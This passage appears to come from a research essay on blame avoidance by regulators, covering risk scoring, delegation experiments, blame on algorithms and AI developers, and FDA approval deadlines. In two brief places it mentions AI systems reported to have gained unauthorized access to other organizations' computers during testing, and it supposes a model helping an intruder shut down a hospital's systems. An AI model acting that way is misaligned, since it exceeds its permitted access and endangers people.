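Black and Baldwin also use an invented example to show that the firm with the highest risk score is not always the best target. Millco presents 80 units of risk, which £5,000 of enforcement would reduce to 20. Scatterco presents 90 units, but it is disorganized and spread over many sites, so the same £5,000 would only reduce its risk to 70. Spending the money on Millco therefore removes three times as much risk. But if Scatterco then has an accident, the inspector will have to explain why the firm with the higher score was not dealt with first. An inspector who fears blame would therefore have a reason to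 choose Scatterco, though Black and Baldwin do not draw that conclusion.

In a crisis, regulators may also lose the power to decide how much risk to tolerate. A published ranking can hurt them, because it records that they chose to give little attention to the firm that failed. In good times, pressure can instead push regulators to be lenient. In 2009 the heads of the FSA and the Bank of England told a parliamentary committee that they would have met political and market hostility if they had tried to rein in the banks before the crash. They had strong reason to spread the blame when they said this, but their account fits the models in which an official is lenient because only strictness draws complaints.

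Some regulators compared their old assessments with what happened later and found that supervisors had overestimated the quality of firms' management and controls by about 30%. Any rule that relies on outside checks, such as a safe harbor with a verified condition, would depend on much the same kind of judgment.

### Risk colonization

*Colonised by Risk* (Rothstein, 2006) offers a broader explanation of why officials describe so much of their work in terms of risk. It distinguishes risks to society, such as pollution, from institutional risks, which are dangers to the regulator's own standing or legal position. Rothstein, Michael Huber and George Gaskell call the process that links the two "risk colonization".

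Rothstein's argument begins with the fact that every regulator fails sometimes, because knowledge and money are limited and some firms disobey. In an old-fashioned ministry, few people might notice these failures. When a government sets up an independent agency, it also demands more audits and reports to make up for the loss of democratic control. The agency must then record its failures and anticipate new ones, so it has more to answer for. Describing its work as risk management helps, because stating a probability means admitting in advance that some decisions will turn out badly. The habit then spreads to areas that people had not thought of as risks to be managed, such as offenders on probation, mental health patients and child welfare.

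An agency can manage institutional risk and risk to the public at the same time, as the British police did when they shared information about offenders. But institutional risk may also crowd out risk to the public, and the same case hints at this. If officials rate many offenders as high risk to protect themselves, the rating partly measures the danger to the officials and is less useful for finding the most dangerous people. Rothstein's examples illustrate the theory but don't measure how often this happens, so they are better for suggesting where to look than for establishing the size of the effect.

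Michael Power, a scholar of auditing, is more skeptical. According to Rothstein, Power sees risk management as a fad and another "ritual of verification" that could end in the "risk management of everything". Hood and Rothstein draw on Power's work on auditing when they discuss written procedures, which give inspectors a trail to check and organizations a "due diligence" defense, whether or not they prevent harm. Black and Baldwin take from Power the point that a society that wants to manage uncertainty has to accept that sometimes nobody is to blame. Otherwise, officials have good reason to keep producing evidence that they did what they were supposed to.

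### Counting defensive decisions

Interviews with senior officials can't show how common self-protection is. In *C. Y. A.*, Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) tried to measure it by surveying 950 managers in a large German public administration. They defined a defensive decision as one in which a manager passes over the best option for the organization and picks one that protects the manager. They then asked the managers how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had "a defensive component".

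On average, managers reported that 2.5 of their ten decisions were defensive. Eighty percent reported at least one defensive decision, and 17% reported five or more. The answers were similar at all levels of the hierarchy.

The sample was not random. The administration had about 20,000 managers, and the invitation went down the ranks by email, with each level asked to forward it to the next. Artinger and colleagues think the true figure is higher, because managers tend to underreport such behavior and bosses who feared bad results may not have passed the invitation on. But "a defensive component" is a looser test than the definition, since a manager could count a decision in which self-protection played some part but did not change the choice.

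Many of the decisions also had little to do with accidents or public blame. Of the examples managers described, 35% were about avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates and 19% about giving in to pressure from superiors. One manager kept a senior colleague they believed was harming the team, and parts of the service stalled for 16 months. Another hired an internal candidate over a better one from outside because superiors wanted it. Few managers saw legal consequences as important. The figure of 2.5 in 10 therefore measures self-protection in general, and the share due to fear of blame after a failure must be smaller.

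About a third of the managers said that elected local politicians directly influenced their work. These managers did not report more defensive decisions than the others, as they should have if political blame were the main cause. Managers nevertheless named politics in 14% of their explanations, and Artinger and colleagues suggest that some may have been using it as a scapegoat.

The climate within the team mattered more. Managers made fewer defensive decisions where colleagues could discuss mistakes openly and looked for the cause of a mistake before looking for someone to blame (a correlation of −0.31). The correlation doesn't show whether the climate or the decisions came first, but a later experiment offers some evidence. In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) gave 315 managers in a large organization invented scenarios. Managers chose defensively more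 often when the scenario combined a team where admitting mistakes was unsafe with a leader who was not open and genuine. Either a safe team or a genuine leader was enough to offset the lack of the other. The researchers estimated that defensive decisions cost the organization 10.8% of its annual revenue, which they call a first estimate.

The results suggest that how an agency usually responds to mistakes could affect its reviewers as much as the formal rule does, although none of these managers was deciding whether to release a dangerous product.

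### Different countries, similar frameworks

Risk-based regulation has spread widely, partly because regulators copy each other. APRA borrowed from Canada and Britain, and regulators in the Netherlands and Indonesia then adapted APRA's version. But regulators have adopted the scoring of risks more easily than the choice of which failures to tolerate.

The Canadian regulator did not formally consider a firm's size in its ratings. Its officials told Black that customers of small firms were entitled to the same attention as customers of large ones, and that the law required it. In practice, it assigned more people to the larger firms. In Europe, food safety directives used to require inspections and did not allow other kinds of checks as a substitute, and some other regulators had to visit firms at intervals fixed by law. Such rules leave a regulator less free to decide which firms to neglect,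 however much it fears blame.

Baldwin and Black (2016), in *Driving priorities in risk-based regulation*, drew on a decade of interviews, mostly in Britain, and found three sets of influences on regulators' priorities: how officials are trained to think about risk, the resources they have, and the need to keep the confidence of politicians and the public. Fear for reputation is therefore a regular part of the explanation, but not all of it. The three influences can reinforce or oppose each other. Ireland's environmental regulator, for example, first ranked the risks from septic tanks on operational grounds, but concerns about political accountability overrode that ranking in 2012–13.

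### Whether the public was safer

Officials can tell an interviewer why they wanted a checklist, but they usually don't know how much harm it prevented. Black and Baldwin point out that if a town goes a year without a salmonella outbreak, the cause might be good inspections, demands from supermarkets, careful food producers or luck. Regulators can better judge their effect on frequent harms. Britain's workplace safety agency can track the number of slips and trips and compare it with changes in its policy, although the link is still uncertain.

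APRA tried to measure its results by the share of supervised money that reached the people it belonged to. The target was 99.95%, and the average since APRA's founding was 99.89%, including the HIH collapse. One official believed that under the new system HIH would have failed sooner and cost less. But officials also told Black that the system had not been properly tested, because too little time had passed and the economy had been too calm.

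The global financial crisis was a harder test, and Australia came through it relatively well. APRA's *Risk based supervision* acknowledges that people disagree about why, with some crediting the strength of the Australian economy. Britain also had a risk-based framework, which had helped inspire APRA's, but its banking system failed.

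## Experiments on who gets blamed

British police and Australian bank supervisors adopted checklists and ratings partly because they expected to need a defense after a failure. The theory of blame avoidance only requires officials to believe that such a defense works. Whether it works depends on how other people react. Researchers can test this by describing the same failure to different groups and changing only who made the decision.

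### Delegation between people

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured blame by letting people pay to punish each other. Students in Zurich played in groups of four. Player A could split 20 points fairly, with 5 each, or unfairly, with 9 each for A and B and 1 each for the other two. A could also leave the choice to B. One of the other two players could then give up a point to deduct up to seven points from the rest of the group. Each point was worth 3 Swiss francs.

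When A chose the unfair split, A lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When A left the choice to B and B chose the unfair split, A lost only 1.31 points, less than a third as much, and B lost 3.96. A also earned more by delegating, because about 40% of the Bs given the choice picked the unfair split. After punishment, A averaged 5.93 points from delegating, 4.80 from choosing fairly and 4.73 from choosing unfairly.

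Players seem to have understood this. Only 17% delegated when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% when somebody could. B had no special knowledge or skill, so A had little reason to delegate except to avoid punishment. When other students played ten rounds, delegation rose from 53% in the first five to 66% in the last five, and the punishers did not learn to recognize it as a way to avoid punishment.

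In another version, A could leave the choice to a computerized die with a 40% chance of the unfair split. After a bad roll, A lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 for choosing the unfair split directly, so using the die reduced A's punishment, but by less than delegating to a person did. Like the die, an automatic trigger in a law leaves nobody else to punish, although people may accept a published rule more readily than a die roll.

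Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern by how much each player raised the probability of the unfair split. If the punishers had guessed everyone's behavior correctly, they would have put that probability at about 39% at the start, 40% after A delegated and 100% after B chose the unfair split. By this measure A was only about 2% responsible, but A received a quarter of the two players' combined punishment.

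The measure implies that people who delegate to someone certain to do harm should keep all the blame. Oexl and Grossman (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, tested this by letting B choose only between two unfair splits. Punishers were still more lenient toward an A who delegated than toward one who chose directly, and they punished the powerless B more. If people react the same way to sign-offs, an employee who signs a safety form may draw blame away from executives despite having had no power to prevent the harm.

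Using a go-between can also backfire. Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?* reports an experiment in which a spokesperson announced an unfair decision that someone else had made. When there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both the spokesperson and the decision-maker more if the spokesperson announced the decision than if the decision-maker did. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered the news.

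### Public services

Citizens judging a public service know much less than the players in these games about who made each decision. James, Jilke and colleagues (2016), in *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, showed 1,000 people in England photographs of badly damaged streets in an invented town. Three groups learned who managed the repairs, and a fourth was not told. Everyone then rated how much they blamed the local politicians on a scale from 0 to 100.

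| What respondents learned | Average blame on politicians |
|---|---|
| Nothing about who managed repairs | 75.4 |
| A unit within the local government managed them | 76.4 |
| A private firm managed them under contract | 77.9 |
| The politicians managed them | 80.6 |

Politicians who managed the repairs themselves drew clearly more blame than those who left them to the in-house unit, and clearly more than politicians in the group that was told nothing about who managed the repairs. Contracting out made no clear difference, although Hood had suggested it would protect politicians. With 250 people in each group and answers this varied, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more, so it could easily have missed a real effect of contracting out.

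*A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"* (Walker, James and colleagues, 2024), a larger study with 3,600 participants, did find that contracting out reduced blame. Such effects were typically weaker in Hong Kong and South Korea than in the West. In the original experiment, delegating reduced blame by at most a few points, and politicians who delegated were still blamed at more than 75 points out of 100. Bartling and Fischbacher's players escaped far more of their punishment by delegating, but the people punishing them had only a few players to choose from and knew exactly what each had done.

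### Delegation to algorithms

Legal scholars have worried that algorithms will protect officials from blame in the same way. A judge can later defend a decision by citing the risk score it followed, but overruling the score leaves a record that seems to prove the judge wrong.

*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) measured blame using a story about a judge who gives a repeat drunk driver probation. The driver then has another drunk-driving accident and kills a pedestrian. In one version, the judge decides alone. In six others, the judge first hears from an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both, and either follows advice to grant probation or overrules advice to imprison. Two samples of 923 and 1,842 people, designed to resemble the American population, rated how much they blamed the judge from 1 to 10. The researchers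 converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

Blame on the judge rose by about 9% of the scale when the judge followed the algorithm and by about 6% when the judge overruled it. Ozer and colleagues had predicted that following the algorithm would reduce blame. Respondents also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce their blame of the judge. Advice from the probation officer had much the same effect as advice from the algorithm. All these effects were small and did not change whether respondents would vote for the judge.

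A second study, with 1,423 people and three of the versions, found no significant differences in blame. The safest conclusion is that the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame, since the evidence that it added blame is weak. Some respondents thought a judge who followed the algorithm should have relied more on personal judgment, and they tended to blame that judge more. The study could not test the opposite mistake, in which a judge jails someone needlessly, because nobody can know what the prisoner would have done if released.

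*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports an experiment with real money at a German university. The 149 participants solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a substitute's would determine another participant's bonus. The substitute was a person for one group and an algorithm for the other. The researchers had set the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The participant whose bonus was at stake could raise or lower the chooser's pay by up to €4.

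On average, people gave rewards even after a failure, so lighter punishment took the form of a larger reward. In the machine group, choosers whose decision led to a failure received an average of €1.30 if they had relied on the algorithm and €0.85 if they had used their own answers. In the human group, the figures were €0.83 for relying on another person and €0.73 for using their own answers. Only the difference in the machine group was statistically significant.

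Feier and colleagues conclude that delegating to a machine reduces blame more than delegating to a person, but they tested each group separately. The benefit of delegating was about €0.35 larger in the machine group, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The experiment gives some evidence that delegating to a machine reduces blame, but only weak evidence that it does so more than delegating to a person.

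Two surveys of citizens' views on public bodies had conflicting results. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands, who held an organization no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by people. Respondents assigned it more responsibility if it had developed the algorithm in-house. An agency that mainly wanted to avoid blame would therefore buy its software, even if it could build something safer.

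Tao, Wan and Wen (2025) surveyed 1,098 people in China for *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information on citizens' blame*. Respondents blamed government authorities less for administrative errors when AI had made or helped make the decision.

### Why the results conflict

| Study | Who might be blamed | What went wrong | Comparison | Real money | Effect of using a machine |
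|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozer and colleagues | A judge | A death | The judge deciding alone | No | Slightly more blame, or no difference |
| Feier and colleagues | A fellow participant | A lost bonus | Using one's own answers | Yes | Less punishment |
| Alon-Barkat and colleagues | A public organization | Discrimination | Human discrimination | No | No discount |
| Tao and colleagues | Government authorities | An administrative error | Human decision-makers | No | Less blame |

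The stakes may explain part of the conflict. After a death, people may look for someone who should have stopped it, while a lost bonus is easier to put down to bad luck. Roles probably matter too. The public expects judges to use their own judgment but doesn't think students have a duty to solve puzzles unaided. Discrimination may also look more like a failure of the whole organization than a clerical error does.

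Differences between countries are a plausible explanation, but a simple contrast between East Asia and the West doesn't fit the evidence well. Walker and colleagues found that delegation usually protected politicians less in Hong Kong and South Korea, whereas AI protected authorities in the Chinese survey. Real money might also make people more careful, since a survey respondent can express anger without losing any. These explanations are guesses because none of the four experiments varied the stakes, the country or the use of money.

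People also disagree about whether it makes sense to blame a machine. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports three studies of harm caused by algorithms. In one, the researchers tried and failed to change how autonomous the AI seemed. Respondents' written answers suggested that their views on whether a machine can be blamed mattered most. Two samples with different views on this could give opposite results even if the institutions involved were the same.

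The form of the question can also make blame appear to shift from one party to another. Ozer and colleagues used a separate scale for each party, so respondents could blame the algorithm without blaming the judge less. When people must divide 100% of the fault, as jurors often do, assigning some to an additional party reduces someone else's share.

### Blame on AI companies

Most of these experiments concern someone who uses an algorithm, but for AI safety rules, how people judge the company that built or deployed it is more important. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants blamed the developer more than they blamed either the AI or the human involved, even though they thought the outcome depended more on the AI than on the developer.

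A British YouGov poll found a similar result after reports that AI systems had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers during internal testing. Fifty-six percent of respondents said the company that built and deployed the system bore the most responsibility, while 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers and 8% chose government or regulators. But the question did not describe a regulator that had examined and approved the system. Such a regulator might face much more blame.

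Mock jurors were less consistent. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 36% of 199 American participants assigned some fault to the AI system. When these participants could no longer blame the AI, they moved part of its share of the fault to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases in which they had blamed it, depending on how the researchers counted.

Even a small shift in blame can be costly for the victim. Someone who is 1% to blame for a $100,000 injury can recover $99,000 under a rule that reduces damages in proportion to fault, but nothing under contributory negligence, a stricter rule. A company can therefore gain from people's tendency to blame the machine even if it did nothing to encourage it.

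### What officials believe

Officials may act as if they are protected from blame even when the public would still blame them. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges could already see whether an algorithm rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges let low- and moderate-risk defendants leave jail without paying bail. The algorithm still calculated risk in the same way.

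*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that 90% of cases in the months before the law had a low or moderate risk rating, but judges granted release without money bail to only 32% of those defendants. After the law, such releases rose by about 50%. Some of the increase came because the law also required judges to consider the ratings, which some had previously ignored. After accounting for this, Albright estimated that the recommendation alone raised releases without money bail by 30–40% among defendants near the border between moderate and high risk.

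Albright also looked at people charged with minor offenses who had no risk factors. Judges learned nothing new from their low ratings, yet lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge would face for a visible mistake. If a released defendant committed another crime, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature", as Albright told McKay. In the threshold model, this lowers *a*, the share of the visible harm for which people blame the reviewer. Halving *a* from 0.9 to 0.45 while leaving *b* at 0.1 raises the reviewer's threshold from 2.7% to 5.3%. Cover can therefore make an overly cautious official less cautious, which is good for the public as long as the official's threshold stays below the best threshold (20% in that example).

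Albright's results are good evidence that recommendations change decisions even when they contain no new information. But Albright observed only the judges' decisions, and fear of blame is just one possible reason for them. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because they respected the legislature's wishes or because following it was easier than explaining a departure.

If Albright is right about the judges, their behavior need not contradict the survey by Ozer and colleagues. Judges may worry more about colleagues, newspapers or political rivals than about the average citizen. Kentucky's recommendation also had a legislature behind it, while the algorithm in the survey had only its designers. Or the judges may have been wrong about how much protection they had.

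Such a mistake could last for a long time, because an official who faces one serious scandal in a career doesn't get the practice that Bartling and Fischbacher's players had. Those players learned over ten rounds what delegation did for them. Feier and colleagues' participants may have made the opposite mistake. If relying on the machine did soften blame, they did not take advantage of it, since 56% delegated to the machine and 46% to a person, a difference that could be due to chance. They mostly delegated when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles.

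Politicians try to pass on some kinds of blame. Schonhage, Baekgaard and Geys (2024), in *The politics of distributing blame and credit*, asked 1,073 local politicians in Norway who was responsible for good and poor results in primary schools. The politicians mostly named school staff in both cases. But they were also keen to blame higher levels of government for poor results, especially when another party was in charge there. We can't tell from their answers whether voters would have accepted the excuse.

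### Blame as a clue

In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) argue that public blame is useful even when people aim it at a machine, which cannot be morally responsible. They distinguish three complaints. People who say they don't understand how a system reached its decision may be pointing to a lack of transparency. People who say it overruled them may have found a design that takes too much authority away from staff. People who say it should never have done such a thing are reporting a breach of a shared moral or safety standard, and a technical repair alone may not fix that breach.

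Their main example is a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, an American health insurer. Families of patients who died allege that the company used an algorithm to refuse care that doctors had approved, even though it knew the tool had a 90% error rate. The company denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made all the coverage decisions. Killoran and Park's approach would treat complaints that the tool overruled doctors as a reason to check how often the reviewers overrode it.

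That is a sensible use of complaints, but Killoran and Park are writing an opinion article and do not test whether the type of complaint matches the type of failure. The experiments give some reason to doubt that it does. James and colleagues changed how much people blamed politicians by changing a short description of who managed street repairs, while the damage stayed the same. Investigators can use blame to decide where to look, but they need other evidence to find out what failed.

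A safety review could also make complaints a less useful clue. If people stop complaining about a company because it has a certificate, investigators will hear less about its failures, whether or not the certificate is good evidence of safety.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested how people judge an AI developer whose model passed a safety review before causing harm. The mock-juror study varied the accident and the legal rules, and *Blaming Humans and Machines* varied the explanations people received and how harmful the decision was. Neither varied whether anyone had checked the system beforehand.

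The result is hard to predict from the existing studies. A review might reduce blame by suggesting that the company took care, or it might shift blame to the reviewer. People might also blame the reviewer without sparing the company, just as Ozer and colleagues' respondents blamed the algorithm without sparing the judge. If the review found the danger and the company released the model anyway, people might blame the company more than if it had never asked for a review.

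To find out, researchers could describe one accident to everyone, such as a model helping an intruder shut down a hospital's computers, after which a patient dies. They would then randomly assign respondents to one of five histories:

- Nobody outside the company examined the model.
- A government agency with no power to block release read the company's safety documents and raised no objection.
- The same agency tested the safeguards itself and found that they worked, but still had no power to block release.
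- An agency with power to refuse release ran the same tests and approved the model.
- An auditor whom the company had chosen and paid ran the tests and certified the model.

Respondents would rate how much blame the company, the reviewer, the user and the AI each deserve, on separate scales. They would then divide 100% of the fault among the people and organizations, and decide how much the company should pay. Comparing the ratings with the shares would show whether the reviewer really takes blame away from the company or only seems to because the shares must add up to 100%. If answers varied as much as they did in James and colleagues' survey, reliably detecting a difference of 4 points would require about 420 people per history, or 2,100 in all.

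Regulators, legislators and company lawyers would predict the public's answers before seeing them. Comparing the predictions with the answers would measure the gap between the protection from blame they expect and the protection they would get. A smaller laboratory experiment could check whether people punish in the way their survey answers suggest. In it, a reviewer would approve a product that then costs another participant real money.

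The comparison between the agency that read documents and the one that tested safeguards matters most for designing safety rules, because it would show whether people give a company more credit for a verified precaution than for paperwork.

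## Statistical studies of drug approval

Researchers can look for blame avoidance in the long record of drug regulation decisions. A company tests a new compound on animals and then, with the FDA's permission, on people. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity, and Phase II and III trials measure safety and benefit in patients. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) reports that about 90% of drugs that enter human trials never win approval. To seek approval, the company files an application of up to 100,000 pages, and the FDA decides whether to allow the drug, at which doses, for which diseases and with which warnings. Once the drug is on sale, anyone who suspects that it has hurt a patient can file a report that names the drug, but nobody files a report when a patient dies waiting for a drug that the FDA is still reviewing.

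### New drugs after 1962

From 1938, a company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling the drug if the agency did not respond within 60 days. A 1962 law, passed after the thalidomide disaster, ended automatic approval and required proof that a drug worked. The efficacy requirement had little to do with thalidomide. As Jason Crawford recounts in The Roots of Progress' *Who regulates the regulators?*, Senator Estes Kefauver had taken up the issue during an inquiry into drug prices, and used the scandal to get a stalled bill through Congress.

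In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman counted about 40 drugs with new chemical compounds introduced each year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterward. He used the size of the drug market to estimate how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed the whole decline to the law.

Patients would have lost nothing if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors learn from experience, so sales of a useless drug should fall after launch. If the law had screened out many such drugs, sales of drugs introduced after 1962 should have held up better than sales of earlier ones, but they held up little or no better. Peltzman concluded that the law had stopped good and bad drugs alike, and that consumers lost about as much as they would have from a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

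Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and that it also fell in countries without the American law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, compared the United States with Britain. Over the 1960s, new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If American research would otherwise have declined as British research did, the law cut its productivity roughly in half. That is a large effect, but much smaller than Peltzman's. Britain also began reviewing drugs in the 1960s, though less strictly, so the comparison may understate the effect of regulation in general.

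None of this is much evidence about fear of blame. Proving that a drug works takes large trials, which would cost the same even if no FDA official feared blame. Peltzman's study is evidence that the 1962 law caused large losses, but the law was Congress's choice rather than the FDA's.

### The best error rate for each disease

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) looked for excess caution more directly by comparing the FDA's standard of proof with the standard that would be best for patients. By convention, a trial's designers accept a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass by luck. Lowering that chance makes it more likely that an effective drug will fail.

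A simplified version shows how the best standard depends on the disease. Suppose half of the drugs in final trials work. Each trial produces a score, which averages 0 for useless drugs and 2.8 for drugs that work, with a standard deviation of 1. Let *R* be the harm from approving a useless drug divided by the harm from refusing one that works. The regulator minimizes expected harm by approving every drug that scores above:

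1.4 + ln(*R*) / 2.8

| Harm from a wrong approval, relative to a wrong refusal (*R*) | Best passing score | Chance that a useless drug passes | Chance that a working drug fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 0.83 | 20% | 2% |
| Equal | 1.40 | 8% | 8% |
| 4.8 times | 1.96 | 2.5% | 20% |
| 10 times | 2.22 | 1.3% | 28% |

In this example, the conventional 2.5% threshold is right only if a wrong approval does nearly five times as much harm as a wrong refusal. That could be true of a drug for mild headaches, but hardly of one for a disease that soon kills patients despite existing treatment.

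Isakov and colleagues used American data on death and disability for 25 of the most lethal diseases to estimate the harms of approving a useless drug and of rejecting an effective one. They also let the size of the trial vary. For pancreatic cancer, they found that the chance of approving a useless drug should be set between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the conventional figure. For prostate cancer, which kills a much smaller share of the people who have it, the best figure was between 1.2% and 1.5%. The usual standard is therefore too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer.

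The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted in The Roots of Progress, said a study of this trade-off showed that the FDA is "far too conservative especially for severe diseases". The prostate result does not fit that summary. If officials simply feared visible harm, they would be too strict about every disease. These results look more like a convention that everyone applies regardless of the disease. Such a convention can still protect officials, because someone who used the same 2.5% as everyone else has less to explain after a disaster than someone who chose 25%. The calculation cannot show whether officials follow the convention for that protection or out of habit.

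It also depends on the assumed benefits and side effects, and it applies more to the convention than to the FDA's actual behavior. The agency often relaxes its standards for serious diseases. For example, it approves many drugs on early signs such as a shrinking tumor, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. Its standard for pancreatic cancer may therefore be less strict in practice than the 2.5% implies.

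### When delay brings blame

If officials delay because nobody blames them for it, they should work faster once somebody does. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies agreed to pay the FDA fees for reviews, and the agency promised to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline. If it missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars that paid for its staff. The deadline for an ordinary drug was 12 months at first and 10 months after 1997. For a "priority" drug, which offered a significant improvement on existing treatments, it was six months.

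Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, point out that anyone can see a missed deadline and that the punishment is quick and certain, whereas the damage to an agency from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. In the threshold formula, a deadline raises *b*, the reviewer's share of blame for delay.

The deadlines clearly affected when the FDA approved drugs. Among priority drugs still under review, the monthly approval rate was about eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. There was no such peak before 1992. When the deadline for ordinary drugs moved from 12 months to 10, their peak moved with it, which is hard to explain except as an effect of the deadline.

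It is much less certain whether the rush made drugs less safe. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times, and reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 1 means that the odds are the same in both groups.

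For drugs approved just before a deadline, the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). The odds of a later "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug label, were 4.4 times as high (1.2 to 20.5). The odds that the manufacturer would stop selling at least one form of the drug were 3.3 times as high (1.5 to 7.5).

The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, senior official Douglas Throckmorton objected that the vast majority of new drugs won approval at or just before the deadline. That July, Carpenter published a correction. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that Carpenter admitted missing four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA's own records had missed some too.

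In the corrected data, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%. Calculated roughly from these rounded percentages, the correction lowered the odds ratio for severe problems from about 5.3 to about 3.4. Based on the corrected percentages, only about 13 of the drugs approved near a deadline and 11 of the others had severe problems. If four of those 13 had belonged with the others, the ratio would have been about 1.7, which could easily be due to chance.

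The 2012 reanalysis by Carpenter and colleagues covered 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority, and the company's experience. The estimated odds ratios were 3.27 for black-box warnings and 6.92 for withdrawals. The published standard errors imply ranges of about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

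Difficult drugs take longer to review, so the drugs left near a deadline may have been riskier from the start. To account for this, Carpenter and colleagues also matched these drugs with similar ones, including some that the FDA had approved at the same stage of review before there were deadlines, and still found the link.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the 2012 data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting the data and adding controls, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Clark Nardinelli, the FDA economist, had also answered the first study, so the agency was in effect defending its own record, as Carpenter was the earlier finding.

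Another study suggests that more review time might not have helped. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, found that drugs with priority review, or with a boxed warning from the start, had more serious problems later. Other easily measured information from the review generally did not predict these problems. But Carpenter and colleagues think the FDA lost time to consult outside experts and write careful labels, and the effect of that is harder to measure. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that they rushed to finish labels at the end of reviews. An extra month would help with labels even if it did not reveal which drugs were dangerous.

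Officials also hurry when no rule requires it. Cohen and colleagues found that December accounted for 15% of American approvals and 21% of those in a sample from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in Asia. No agency in the study had a formal December target, and the FDA's reporting year ends in September. Drugs approved during these surges had significantly more reports of serious harm, including deaths.

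Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators like to finish pending work and lean toward approval because people count approved drugs immediately, while injuries may take years to emerge. In the usual account, regulators instead lean toward refusal because injuries are so visible. Both could be right, since an official facing a year-end count may worry more about that count than about an injury that might happen years later.

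Faster review can still be good for patients overall. Cohen and colleagues estimated that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they could not count the people the drugs had helped. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access under the 1992 law saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that at most about 56,000 years were lost, even if the law was to blame for all the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew. If these estimates are roughly right, the FDA had been too slow before 1992, and fear of blame for delay brought it closer to the best threshold, even if some hurried decisions were bad.

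### Does approval move liability?

Under American law, whether passing a government review also protects a company in court depends on whether its product is a medical device or a drug.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure. The Supreme Court ruled that Riegel could not sue under New York law over the device's design or labeling, because the FDA had approved it and a 1976 statute barred states from adding their own safety requirements. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), Diana Levine, a musician, had lost an arm to gangrene after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but the Court let Levine keep a jury award against the manufacturer, partly because Congress had never enacted a similar bar for prescription drugs. The Court also said that lawsuits can uncover dangers the FDA has missed.

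Approval does not shift liability by itself. Congress shifted it for medical devices through a statutory provision, and an AI law could require the same review with or without such a provision.

The depth of the review also matters. The FDA spent on average about 1,200 hours on a full device application, but only about 20 hours on a device that its maker presented as similar to one already on sale. In 1996 the Court had allowed injured patients to sue over devices that went through the shorter process. The full review came closer to a verified condition, in the terms used for safe harbors, although the FDA still relied heavily on the company's own tests.

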